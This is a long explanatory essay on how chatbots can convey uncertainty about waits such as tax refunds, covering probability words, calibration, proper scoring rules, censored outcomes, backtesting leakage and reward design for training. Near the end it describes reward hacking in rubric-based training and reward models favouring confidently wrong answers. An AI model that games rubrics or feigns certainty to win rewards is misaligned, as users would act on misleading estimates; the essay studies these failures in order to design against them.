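Some participants read a sentence giving a time and the chance that the bus would arrive then or later. When the stated chance was 60% or 99%, they did almost as well as people shown a 20-dot display, but when it was 85%, they did about as badly as people given no information about uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people may treat 85% as near certainty. Interval plots, the display closest to a range stated in words, were among the weaker displays. The experiment therefore supports telling people about uncertainty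 more strongly than it supports giving them a range.

The gain also depended on practice. People using the best displays improved by about 5 points over the experiment, but someone who asks about a tax refund once a year gets almost no feedback to learn from.

Unlike a fixed bus display, a chatbot can learn what the user is planning. If a user has waited 21 days for a refund and has rent due in another 30, the assistant can say, "There's about a one-in-three chance that the refund won't arrive in time." If the user hasn't mentioned a deadline, the assistant could put the main information from a dotplot into a sentence: "Of ten refunds still outstanding at this point, about three arrive within a week and seven within a month, but one or two take over three months." Fernandes and colleagues did not test sentences like this, which may not work as well as the graphs.

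### What people and models mean by "likely"

An assistant can also use words such as "likely", which fits OpenAI's default of avoiding percentages. But the model may use the word for one probability and the user may read it as another. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for 80% when a human reader assumes about 65%.

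That difference could change what a user does. In the earlier rent example, a loan cost $30 and paying late cost $100, so borrowing made sense if the chance of a late refund was above 30%. Suppose the assistant says the refund is "likely" to arrive in time and means 80%. The chance of a late refund is then 20%, and the user should skip the loan. A user who takes "likely" to mean 65% will think that chance is 35% and borrow, paying $30 to avoid an expected cost of $20.

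The gap for "likely" may be smaller with newer models. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 expressions and compared them with averages from 20 studies of people. Models and people ranked the expressions in the same order and agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The models' numbers were higher for most of the others. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people, though some people put it near zero and others near 50%.

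In the human studies, the averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, while the models' averages add up to about 96, so the models were about 5 points higher per word. They were closer to people on "likely" than on "unlikely", so the gap for "likely" was probably under 5 points, far less than the 15 in Kejriwal's example. The results may differ because the studies tested different models. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) tested older ones, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while Petridis and colleagues included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

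Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's final number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was off by 28 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time.

The simplest remedy is to put a number beside the word, as in "likely, about four times in five". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that people prefer to express uncertainty in words but receive it in numbers. It also warns that a model's numbers can look better grounded than they are, which is a reason to round the frequency and to give one only when the assistant has some basis for it.

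### When the advice comes from a chatbot

Findings about human advisers seem to apply at least partly to computer forecasts. Gaertig and Simmons attributed the advice to a statistical model in 10 of their 12 studies from 2023. In the two with a human adviser, intervals increased advice-following by 4 and 6 points, so the effect does not depend on whether the adviser is a machine or a person. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports that 69 people making forecasts gave a personal AI and a human expert the same average weight, 0.55, but with so few people, the true weights could differ considerably.

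According to *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people tend to overestimate how accurate language models' answers are, and longer explanations make them more confident even when the extra length adds no accuracy. Matching the wording to the model's own confidence reduced the overestimate. A range with a stated assumption is longer than a single figure, so it might seem more reliable for that reason alone.

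People respond to a chatbot's confidence, but the effects are often small. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, with various signs of confidence, such as labels and percentages, or with none. The signs had a small effect on people's first impressions, but this effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Someone who asks when a refund will arrive may not learn whether the answer was correct for weeks, so the first impression has longer to influence their plans. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain (about 5.9 compared with 5.6 on a seven-point scale).

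Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right, and others thought it was the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer. "Eight in ten refunds like this arrive within that time" is harder to misread in these ways than "80% confident".

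Reports conflict on whether hedging by chatbots helps users. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved trust, satisfaction and accuracy. Reliability may explain the difference. If a model hedges mainly on wrong answers, people can tell which ones to check, but if it hedges equally on right and wrong answers, they will reject more of both. Adding "but this can vary" to every duration therefore doesn't help users decide which ones to check.

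*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that access to AI advice made people less willing to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid to be accurate. In one of its studies, people with access to the advice withheld judgement about 16 percentage points less often than people without it, and were correct about 18 points less often. This supports declining to give a figure when no reference class fits, although the experiment did not compare a single figure with a range.

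### An experiment on real waits

To settle the dispute for durations, researchers would need to follow people through real waits. They could recruit people waiting for tax refunds and randomly give each one a chatbot answer containing the median alone, the median with an 80% range, the median with a narrower range and the assumption behind it, or the median with "I'm not sure". The answers should be about equally long, and the figures should come from recent records instead of the model's estimates, so that the experiment tests the form of the answer and not the model's knowledge.

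Each participant would then name the day they were counting on having the money by, and lose part of a bonus for each day the refund came before or after it. For half of each group, each day late would cost nine times as much as each day early, so the best date would be the upper end of the 80% range. For the other half, early and late days would cost the same, so the best date would be the median. If people given a range adapt their dates to the penalties better than people given only the median, the range helped them plan.

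When each refund arrived, the researchers would ask the participant whether they would rely on the assistant again. The most informative refunds would be those arriving after the median but within the range, about 40% of the total if the range is well calibrated. These refunds would be later than the figure given to people who saw only the median, but not later than the upper limit given to people who saw the range. If ranges protect trust, the people who saw the range should be more willing to rely on the assistant again in these cases.

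The researchers should also look separately at the one refund in ten that arrives after the upper end of the range, because giving a range might make the disappointment worse in those cases. With 1,000 people in each group, there would be about 100 such refunds per group, enough to detect a difference in trust of about 0.4 standard deviations but not a much smaller one. The main comparison, with 400 people per group, could detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting a 3-point difference in how often people follow the advice, like the one Gaertig and Simmons found, would take nearly 4,000 people per group.

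## How to check answers against what happened

Suppose an assistant tells a user on day 21 that a refund has an 80% chance of taking another 2 to 129 days, and it takes another 150. The answer may still have been good, because even well-calibrated 80% ranges miss one time in five. The other possibility is that the assistant is overconfident. If that would mean its 80% ranges contain the true wait only half the time, the miss multiplies the odds of overconfidence by 2.5, while a hit would have divided them by 1.6. Ten answers are more informative, because a well-calibrated assistant has a 3% chance of getting five or fewer right, while the overconfident one has a 62% chance. With 100 answers, luck typically moves the share of hits by only about 4 percentage points.

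### Coverage and sharpness

Coverage, the share of ranges that contain the outcome, is easy to game if it is the only measure. An assistant asked for 80% ranges could tell four in five users that their refund will take between a second and a hundred years, and tell the rest that it will arrive at exactly noon tomorrow. Its coverage would be about 80%, but none of its answers would be useful.

Researchers therefore also measure *sharpness*, or how narrow the ranges are. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), Gneiting and Raftery point out that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the outcomes. The usual advice is to make ranges as narrow as possible while keeping coverage near the stated level (*Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health*, 2020).

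The better calibrated of two forecasts can be the less useful one. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, where one of 100 cardinals will become Pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, and one of them wins. The second forecast is much more useful, but it looks badly calibrated because 20% of the front-runners became Pope, rather than 10%.

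### The interval score

The *interval score*, by which Epstein and colleagues judged their widened FermiEval ranges, combines width and misses in one number. For an 80% range,

score = width + 10 × (distance from the range to the outcome, if it falls outside)

and lower is better. If the refund takes 35 days, a range of 10 to 20 days scores 10 + 10 × 15 = 160. A range of 5 to 40 days contains the outcome, so it scores only its width, 35. If the refund takes 15 days, the narrow range wins by 10 to 35. Comparing two ways of making ranges therefore requires an average over many refunds.

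*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) gives the multiplier as 2 divided by the share of outcomes that should fall outside the range. For an 80% range, that is 2 / 0.2, or 10. Moving the upper end out by a day adds 1 to every score and takes 10 off the score of each refund that arrives after the new upper end. This lowers the average score as long as more than one refund in ten arrives beyond the upper end, so the best upper end is the 90th percentile. Likewise, the best lower end is the 10th percentile. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by giving the range they believe in. A score with this property is a *proper scoring rule*, and it is *strictly proper* if every other forecast does worse on average.

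Gneiting and Raftery compared three ways of making 95% ranges for a simulated process that was easier to predict at some times than at others. The table gives averages over 100,000 forecasts.

| Range | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True percentiles at each moment | 95.0% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Same range every time | 95.1% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest on average | 95.0% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

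The last method's ranges shrink to a single point when the process is hardest to predict. The interval score penalizes the large misses that result, but coverage and width alone would make this method look best.

In the invented refund example, giving everyone on day 21 the blended range of 2 to 129 days scores 218 on average. Giving everyone the routine range of 1 to 23 days scores 320. The routine range is 105 days narrower, but reviewed refunds fall so far outside it that its average score is worse.

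### Scoring a whole distribution

If a model gives a probability for every possible duration, researchers often use the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. For any day s, the forecast contains a probability, F(s), that the refund arrives by then. The truth is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't, and the squared gap between the two is the *Brier score* for that day. The CRPS adds up these squared gaps over all times:

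CRPS(F, t) = ∫ (F(s) − 1{s ≥ t})² ds

Here t is the actual duration, and 1{s ≥ t} is 0 before t and 1 from then on. The result is in days, and lower is better. If a forecast puts all its probability on a single date, its CRPS is the number of days by which that date is wrong, so the same score works for single figures and full distributions. On day 21, the single figure of 14 days is wrong by 38 days on average. The correct blended distribution has an average CRPS of about 30 days, and knowing which kind of refund it was could reduce that to about 22.

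*Predicting days alive and out of hospital using ordinal-binning gradient-boosting regression* (2026) applies the CRPS to 168,750 test cases and reports how far the model's average score falls below that of a naive forecast. In the refund example, the average score is about a quarter lower when the kind of refund is known than when the blended distribution is used.

People seldom want a whole distribution from a chatbot. Bracher and colleagues describe a *weighted interval score* that approximates the CRPS using a median and one or more ranges. For a median and an 80% range, it is

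(0.5 × error of the median + 0.1 × interval score) / 1.5

If the refund takes 35 days, the answer "about 14 days, but anywhere from 2 to 129" scores (10.5 + 12.7) / 1.5, or about 15 days. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects epidemic forecasts, uses the median and 11 ranges. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) also uses those 11 ranges, and reports the interval score for the 80% range separately.

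### Days or ratios

Long waits dominate an average score measured in days. Even with the right range for each kind of refund, the interval score averages about 33 for routine refunds and 293 for reviewed ones, so a big improvement on routine refunds would barely change the overall score. One remedy is to report the score for each kind separately.

Another method is to score the logarithms of the durations. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) explains that an error in logarithms depends on the ratio of forecast to outcome, so predicting 2 days for a 4-day wait gets the same penalty as predicting 30 days for a 60-day wait. Taking logarithms keeps percentiles in the same order, so the 80% range the assistant actually believes is still the best one to give.

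However, changing the scale can reverse a comparison. Suppose the refund takes 8 days. In days, the range of 10 to 20 scores 30 and beats the range of 5 to 40, which scores 35. In doublings, the first range is 1 wide and misses by 0.32, so it scores 4.2 and loses to the second, which is 3 wide and scores 3. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) warns of such reversals with the CRPS. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results. Ratios suit a test that mixes hold times with tax refunds, while days better reflect what matters to someone with rent due.

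### Cases that are still open

Some refunds won't have arrived by the day of any check. Each is a *censored outcome*, a case where the record shows only a minimum duration. Leaving these cases out makes short estimates look more accurate than they are.

Suppose waits are exponential with a mean of 60 days, and a company checks every case 30 days after it starts. By then, 39% have ended. The median wait among these is 13 days, while the true median is 42. A range of 2 to 26 days covers 80% of the finished cases, so it would look like a perfect 80% range, but it contains only 31% of all waits. Recording the open cases as 30-day waits still gives the wrong median, 30 days.

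*Survival analysis*, the branch of statistics that studies the time until events such as deaths and machine failures, also counts the time that open cases have lasted so far. Of 1,000 such waits, about 393 end within 30 days, after 13.8 days on average, and the other 607 have lasted 30 days so far. Together they add up to about 23,600 days of waiting. Dividing that by the 393 endings gives 60 days per ending, which is the true mean.

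This shortcut requires a constant hazard rate. The Kaplan–Meier estimate works without one. It divides the wait into stages and counts each case only while somebody is following it. Suppose a company follows 100 refunds for 10 days, and 20 arrive. It then keeps following a random 40 of the remaining 80, and 10 of those arrive by day 20. The estimated share still outstanding is 80% after 10 days and 80% × 75% = 60% after 20. Counting 30 arrivals among 100 refunds would give 70%.

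### Scores that use open cases

The *logarithmic score* of a finished case is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual duration. For an open case, the forecast probability of lasting beyond the last check replaces the density. The CRPS can also include open cases if the squared gaps are added up only to the day of the last check. The table applies both scores to the 60-day example and compares the correct forecast with an exponential forecast whose mean is 14 days, about the average of the finished cases.

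| Score (lower is better) | Correct forecast, mean 60 days | Short forecast, mean 14 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithmic, finished cases only | 4.32 | 3.62 |
| Logarithmic, all cases | 2.00 | 2.72 |
| CRPS, finished cases only | 20.1 | 5.3 |
| CRPS up to day 30, all cases | 4.6 | 9.4 |

With finished cases only, the short forecast wins on both scores. With all cases, the correct one does.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) proves that the logarithmic score remains strictly proper when extended to open cases. Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022) reach the same result from somewhat different assumptions in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* They also show that an earlier adaptation, the survival CRPS, is not proper. It adds up squared gaps beyond the day of the check for finished cases, but stops at that day for open cases. Finished cases therefore penalize a forecast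 for allowing long waits, and open cases do not offset this penalty. In the 60-day example, the survival CRPS gives the correct forecast a score of 9.0 and a forecast with a mean of 40 days a better score of 6.7.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by cutting off the forecast where the record ends. If the record ends at day 30, all the probability of longer waits is combined into one outcome, "later than day 30". This yields proper versions of the logarithmic score, the CRPS, the Brier score and a score for percentiles. The paper also tests scores that use the forecast to fill in the missing outcomes. In one simulation, three of these ranked the correct forecast last of five.

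For ranges, Taggart and colleagues cap both the range and the outcome at the day of the check. At day 30, a range of 6 to 138 days and one of 6 to 50 days both become 6 to 30, so the check can't distinguish them. The correct 80% range in the 60-day example ends at 138 days, so testing its upper end would require following cases for more than four months.

Events that may never happen, such as the arrival of a lost parcel, can cause another bias. Zobolas and colleagues find that a common version of the Brier score then favours forecasts that are too short. In their formula, the bias comes from cases with neither an ending nor a last check. Suppose these make up 5% of cases, 30% of parcels are truly outstanding on a given day, and a case has a 60% chance of still being under observation by then. The forecast with the best expected score would put the share outstanding at 24% instead of the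 true 30%. A company can prevent this by recording a last-check date for every open case.

### Scoring an answer with an "if" in it

The refund estimate "About a week if it's being processed normally, about two months if it's under review" contains two forecasts, and only one of them will apply. Once the records show which one, the evaluator should score only that forecast. Counting "two months" as a miss for a routine refund would penalize the assistant for a prediction it didn't make.

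The score must also include the probability that the assistant gave to each branch. Otherwise "about a week, provided it isn't under review" would escape any penalty for the 42% of refunds on day 21 that are under review. With logarithmic scores, the total is

−log(probability given to the branch that applied) − log(density that its forecast gave to the actual duration)

Gneiting and Raftery note that a sum of proper scores is also proper, so an assistant gets the best expected total by giving its honest probabilities for both parts. On day 21, an assistant that puts the chance of a review at the correct 42% scores 0.68 on average for the first part, compared with 1.02 if it still uses the 10% from the day of filing.

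If an assistant mentions only one branch, it has given no probability to score. Researchers could ask it separately how likely the other branch is and how long the wait would be in that case. If a refund is still open and nobody knows whether it is under review, researchers can score the assistant's blended probability, across both branches, that the refund would still be open by now.

Interval scores, where lower is better, can measure how much separate answers improve on a blended one. On day 21, the correct ranges for the two kinds of refund have an average score of 141, compared with 218 for the blended range. For users who can't find out which branch applies, scoring the blended distribution is fairer.

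### Where outcomes could come from

A developer could check answers against records that organizations already keep, such as parcel scans, permit dates, repair tickets and refund dates. These records include people who would never report back themselves. But the developer would need access to the records and users' permission to match them to conversations. The records may also measure something other than what the user asked about. For example, a tax office logs the day it sends a refund, but the user wants to know when the money will reach their account. If a permit office deletes withdrawn applications, its records may be missing the slowest cases, because some people withdraw after they give up waiting.

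Nobody keeps such records for many everyday waits, such as how long an ankle hurts, so the assistant would have to ask users. Suppose it contacts 1,000 people after a month, when 800 have their refund and 200 don't. If 10% of the first group and 40% of the second reply, it hears from 80 of each and concludes that half the refunds are late, rather than a fifth. If people reply mainly to say thank you, it will underestimate the share of late refunds. These missing replies differ from ordinary censored outcomes because whether someone replies depends on how the wait went. Jonkers and colleagues note that this kind of bias generally can't be identified from the observed data alone. Contacting a random sample of the users who didn't reply again, or checking their official records, would help measure it.

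The answer can also affect the outcome. A user who hears that a review is likely may call the tax office, send a missing form and get the refund sooner.

Computer run times are much easier to collect. *How Long Will My Language Model Run?* (2026) had models predict the duration of computing jobs that take about a second. On 16 test configurations, Claude's average error was 19% without examples and 8% with five. Every prediction in both conditions was within a factor of two of the actual time, so a test that checked only for that would have missed the improvement. The outcomes are known almost immediately, and none are still pending when the predictions are scored, but skill at predicting run times may not carry over to predicting how long refunds take.

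### Testing models on the past

The cleanest test is to record a model's answers about open cases and wait for the outcomes. Because that can take months, researchers often *backtest*, asking a model to forecast from a past date when they already know what happened next. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways this can make a model look better than it is.

The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose a test held in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model given the test date can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not be confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published collection and 10% in another had this flaw. A backtest that used only refunds that had arrived by June would have it too, because the model could rule out any wait that ran past June.

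Questions written from old news reports have a related problem because reporters mostly cover things that happened. In one set of yes-or-no questions made this way, even weak classifiers got over 80% right by using shortcuts.

Restricting a search engine to old pages doesn't reliably hide what happened later either. Websites update pages without changing the date. If a tax office replaced last year's processing times this way, the search would show the new ones. Current ranking methods also favour topics that later became important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" in pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology.

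A model's training data may also include information about events after its official cutoff. GPT-4o's cutoff was October 2023, but when the researchers' prompt gave it as November, the model produced the correct date for a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. This may have been a guess, because in October newspapers had already discussed a possible visit. Testing a model only on events from after its release is safer.

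Outcomes from the same period often have a common cause. If one election affects most of the questions in a test, a forecaster who treats its result as certain may well beat an honest forecaster by luck. A slow year at the tax office delays many refunds at once, so 10,000 refunds from one season are much weaker evidence than 10,000 spread over several. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several periods.

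### How SocietyBench scores dates

Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent leakage in *SocietyBench* by disguising real events. They built timelines of five events, including the American dispute over banning TikTok, replaced the names, and shifted all the dates in each timeline by the same amount, up to 180 days. At 25 points in each timeline, a model saw what had happened so far, predicted the dates of later events, and gave probabilities for yes-or-no questions. Restoring the real names and dates improved scores on the yes-or-no questions by only 1 point out of 100 on average.

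The method for scoring a date divides the 90 days after the cutoff into three buckets of about 30 days. It marks a band around the true date that extends by the size of the error in each direction, and cuts off any part outside the event's bucket. The penalty is the share of the bucket that the band covers. If an event happens on day 10 and the model predicts day 16, the band runs from day 4 to day 16. It covers 12 of the 30 days, so the prediction scores 60 out of 100. For this event, any error of 20 days or more scores zero, so being wrong by a year scores the same as being wrong by three weeks. The average gives more weight to events soon after the cutoff.

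GPT-5.5 scored highest on dates at 74.6, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 70.0, and the weakest of the six models scored 62.6. Wang and colleagues say that always guessing the middle of the bucket would score about 50. But by their formula, that guess never scores below 50 and would average about 62 if events were spread evenly. So the weakest models may have done no better than this guess, although the guesser has the advantage of knowing which bucket the event falls in.

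SocietyBench also tests date predictions only for events that did happen, and it scores only those within 90 days of the cutoff. This has the same bias as scoring only finished refunds, because a model that predicts everything will happen soon loses no points on the events that took longer.

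## How the behaviour could be trained

Any score that separates good duration answers from bad ones can also serve as a reward for training a model. But when the refund arrives, the date can only be used to score the assistant's *estimate*, meaning the duration and range it gave. The date doesn't show whether the assistant should have mentioned a possible review, asked about it first, or said "probably". Those choices are part of the assistant's *conduct*, and a developer has to decide what good conduct is before rewarding it.

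### Rewarding good forecasts

In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers to the same question, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. A proper scoring rule can supply the reward. Suppose a user on day 21 needs the refund within 30 days, and the true chance of that is 67%. The model answers four times, with forecasts of 50%, 65%, 80% and 95%. After day 30, each forecast's reward is the negative of its Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome. A forecast's *advantage* is its reward minus the average of the four rewards. Training makes the reasoning behind forecasts with a positive advantage more likely and the reasoning behind the others less likely.

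| Forecast | Advantage if the refund is in time | Advantage if it is late | Average over many such refunds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | −0.146 | +0.304 | +0.002 |
| 65% | −0.019 | +0.131 | +0.031 |
| 80% | +0.064 | −0.086 | +0.014 |
| 95% | +0.101 | −0.349 | −0.047 |

If a single refund comes in time, the 95% forecast looks better than the 65% forecast, even though 95% was badly overconfident. The 65% forecast does better only over many refunds.

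Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, in this way. They used 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, with forecasts made 7 to 90 days ahead, and sampled eight answers to each. They repeated the training with five strictly proper rules, which penalise errors differently. For example, the logarithmic score penalises confident misses especially heavily, while Beta(8,8) is sensitive mainly to forecasts near 50%. The table shows results on 965 new questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

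| Reward used in training | Brier score | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 |

Lower is better in both columns. Giving every question the overall rate of "yes" outcomes, 28.5%, would produce a Brier score of 0.204, so the best training roughly doubled the model's lead over that baseline. The differences among the top four rules are small, and the main comparison trained the model only once with each, so luck could explain them. Beta(8,8) did clearly worse on calibration. It would also be a poor choice for durations, because the ends of an 80% range depend on probabilities near 10% and 90%, where that rule's score hardly changes.

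Many training programs also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ALPHABET* that this can change which forecast training favours. In the refund example, rewards vary about 2.6 times as much when the refund is late, so the division gives late refunds less weight in training. With many samples spread evenly over the same four forecasts, training would push the model towards 84% instead of 67%. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the division made forecasts too extreme but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Turtel and colleagues left the division out.

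### Rewarding a set of guesses

The obvious reward, closeness to the true number of days, would train the model to give the same answer each time the question is repeated. On day 21, a squared-error penalty would train it to answer 43 days, and an absolute-error penalty would train it to answer 14. Either penalty would remove the spread among repeated answers, which is a useful sign of how uncertain the model is.

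Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, keep the spread by scoring 12 answers together. They treat the answers as one distribution and reward it with the negative of its CRPS, which for a set of guesses is

−(average distance from the truth) + ½ × (average distance between guesses)

Each guess then earns the reward for the whole set minus the reward for the set without that guess. In their example, the guesses are 3, 4 and 8 and the true value is 5. The full set scores −0.89. Without the 3 it would score −1.00, and without either the 4 or the 8 it would score −1.25. The 4 and the 8 therefore earn 0.36 each, and the 3 earns 0.11. A squared-error reward would rank the 8 last, even though it is the only guess above the true value.

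Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict running times, memory use and chemical properties. Its predictions of how long programs would run on graphics chips had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the true values, against 0.61 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.60 with a squared-error reward. Calibration improved much more. Averaged over five datasets, the coverage of the model's 90% ranges was off by 3 percentage points, against 15 for fine-tuning and 42 for squared error, after all three had received the same statistical correction.

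The formula slightly favours narrow distributions. Its average distance between guesses includes each guess's distance from itself, which is always zero, so with 12 guesses the spread gets only 11/12 of the weight it should. A bigger practical problem is that users see only one answer. An assistant could sample 12 guesses without showing them and report their percentiles, or a developer could train the model to write a range directly, using the interval score as the reward.

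### Learning from waits that have not ended

These methods need a finished wait, and dropping the unfinished ones would teach the model to expect short waits. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, show how to train on a record that says only "more than 30 days". The model writes every duration with the same number of digits, such as 031 or 120. A number above 030 either starts with a digit above 0, or starts with 0 and has a second digit above 3, or starts with 03 and has a third digit above 0. Suppose the model gives these steps probabilities of 10%, 30% and 90%, each assuming that the earlier digits match, and gives a 3 in second place 10%. The total is

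0.10 + 0.90 × (0.30 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 45%

When a record stops before the wait ends, training raises the total probability the model gives to all later days, without pushing it towards any particular day. Yan and colleagues report better predictions for drug-safety measurements, about a third of which were only bounds, and more accurate predicted distributions for the running times of code. The method assumes that records stop for reasons unrelated to how long the wait would have lasted, which would be false for users who stop replying because they have given up on a refund.

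*CACSurv* (2026) rewards a model for ranking cancer patients correctly by survival time. A patient still alive at 12 months outlived one who died at 8, whatever happened later, so the reward can use unfinished cases without assuming how long they will last. But a model could rank every patient correctly while predicting half the true survival time for each.

### Practice on computer programs

Training on a computer program's running time can give a signal in minutes, rather than the weeks it takes with refunds. In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 12,388 kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, with measured running times. The collection took 600 hours of chip time, or about three minutes per kernel. They trained GPT-OSS-20B to read a kernel's code and give probabilities for eight speed ranges relative to a reference kernel.

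One version of the training rewarded only the right band, and two others added a Brier score or a CRPS. "Speed recovered" in the table compares the fastest kernel among the model's top-ranked candidates with the fastest overall, averaged over several shortlist sizes. The last column is how far the model's top choice was from the measured speed-up, in multiples of the reference speed.

| Reward | Calibration error | Speed recovered | Error of top choice |
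| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 0.441 | 82.9% | 0.64 |
| Right band only | 0.410 | 81.6% | 0.76 |
| Right band and CRPS | 0.416 | 81.8% | 0.74 |
| Right band and Brier | 0.335 | 84.9% | 0.77 |

Rewarding only the right band made confidence a worse guide to error, because the model became confident about some kernels it got badly wrong. Adding the Brier score made high confidence a much better sign of a small error. But all three versions moved the model's top choice further from the truth, and even the best one had a calibration error of 33 percentage points. The two-point gain in speed recovered is also smaller than the typical variation of nearly four points between repeats of the untrained model.

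The researchers trained only on kernels that ran successfully. A refund model trained the same way would have no examples of lost parcels or of refunds that the tax office refused.

### Forecasting the same event again

A user may ask about the same refund on day 1, day 21 and day 42. Ye and colleagues built AlphaBet to train a model, GLM-4.5-Air, for this kind of repeated forecasting. The model forecast 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, each on about four dates. It could search and read only news published by the date of each forecast. Each event's outcome was used to reward all the forecasts of that event.

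On new events, the Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the score adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so the scores are higher than those from Turtel and colleagues. Training on one date per event, with the same number of updates, lowered the score only to 0.668. The advantage of training on several dates was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed and 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

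To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers gave the articles each version had found to the same readers. The trained version's articles lowered the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016. When both models were given the same articles, the trained model's score was about 0.06 lower than the untrained model's. So the model mainly got better at turning evidence into probabilities, which is also most of what an assistant has to do when a user supplies the facts about a refund.

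If a refund arrives on day 50, trainers could use that date to score the answers given on all three days. The model could learn from such cases that a long silence makes a review more likely. However, a thousand refunds with three forecasts each would still provide only a thousand outcomes.

### A rubric for duration answers

To train conduct, a developer can write down the desired behaviour and have another model judge whether responses follow it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes a constitution, whose principles apply to every question, from a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a particular question or type of question. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec includes the principle that the assistant should state its assumptions, while a rubric for the refund on day 21 would list the specific assumption to state.

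| Criterion | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Gives a typical duration | 2 |
| Gives a range | 2 |
| Names the assumption that matters most (no review) | 3 |
| Stays under 50 words | 1 |
| Adds a caveat that would fit any question, such as "times may vary" | −2 |

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) describes the usual way to calculate a reward from a rubric. The model gets points for each good feature it includes and each bad one it avoids, and its reward is the sum of those points divided by the total available, which is 10 here. "About a week, or anything from a day to three weeks, unless your return is under review" scores 1. "Anywhere from a day to five months, but times may vary" scores 0.3.

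An answer that replaced the week with an hour and the three weeks with a day would also score 1, so the rubric has to be combined with a score based on outcomes. Ye and colleagues similarly combined an outcome score with deductions for badly formatted answers. They prove that such deductions leave the best forecast unchanged if the model can avoid them while still giving that forecast. The criterion "gives a range" meets this condition, but "gives a range of less than two weeks" would reward false confidence.

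The criteria also have to change with the question. If a user could mean either a shop refund or a tax refund, an answer should earn points for covering both or asking which one the user means. If the question is when there will be a Mars colony, an answer should earn points for not naming a single year. A criterion about wording could check whether "likely" matches how often the model makes the same guess when asked repeatedly. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* found that most models' hedges were poorly calibrated by default, and that explicit instructions or fine-tuning improved them.

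Judges can apply a criterion too literally. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against developers' published rules. Under one OpenAI rule, the assistant should help prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice. The judges marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, even though those instructions might save someone. A judge looking for "a range" could likewise fail the answer "about a week if it's routine, about two months if it's under review", unless the rubric allows separate answers.

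### Ratings that reward sounding sure

Many developers also train assistants on preferences. Human or AI judges choose between pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The judges usually choose long before anyone could know when, for example, a refund arrived, so they may well prefer an answer that confidently gives the wrong date.

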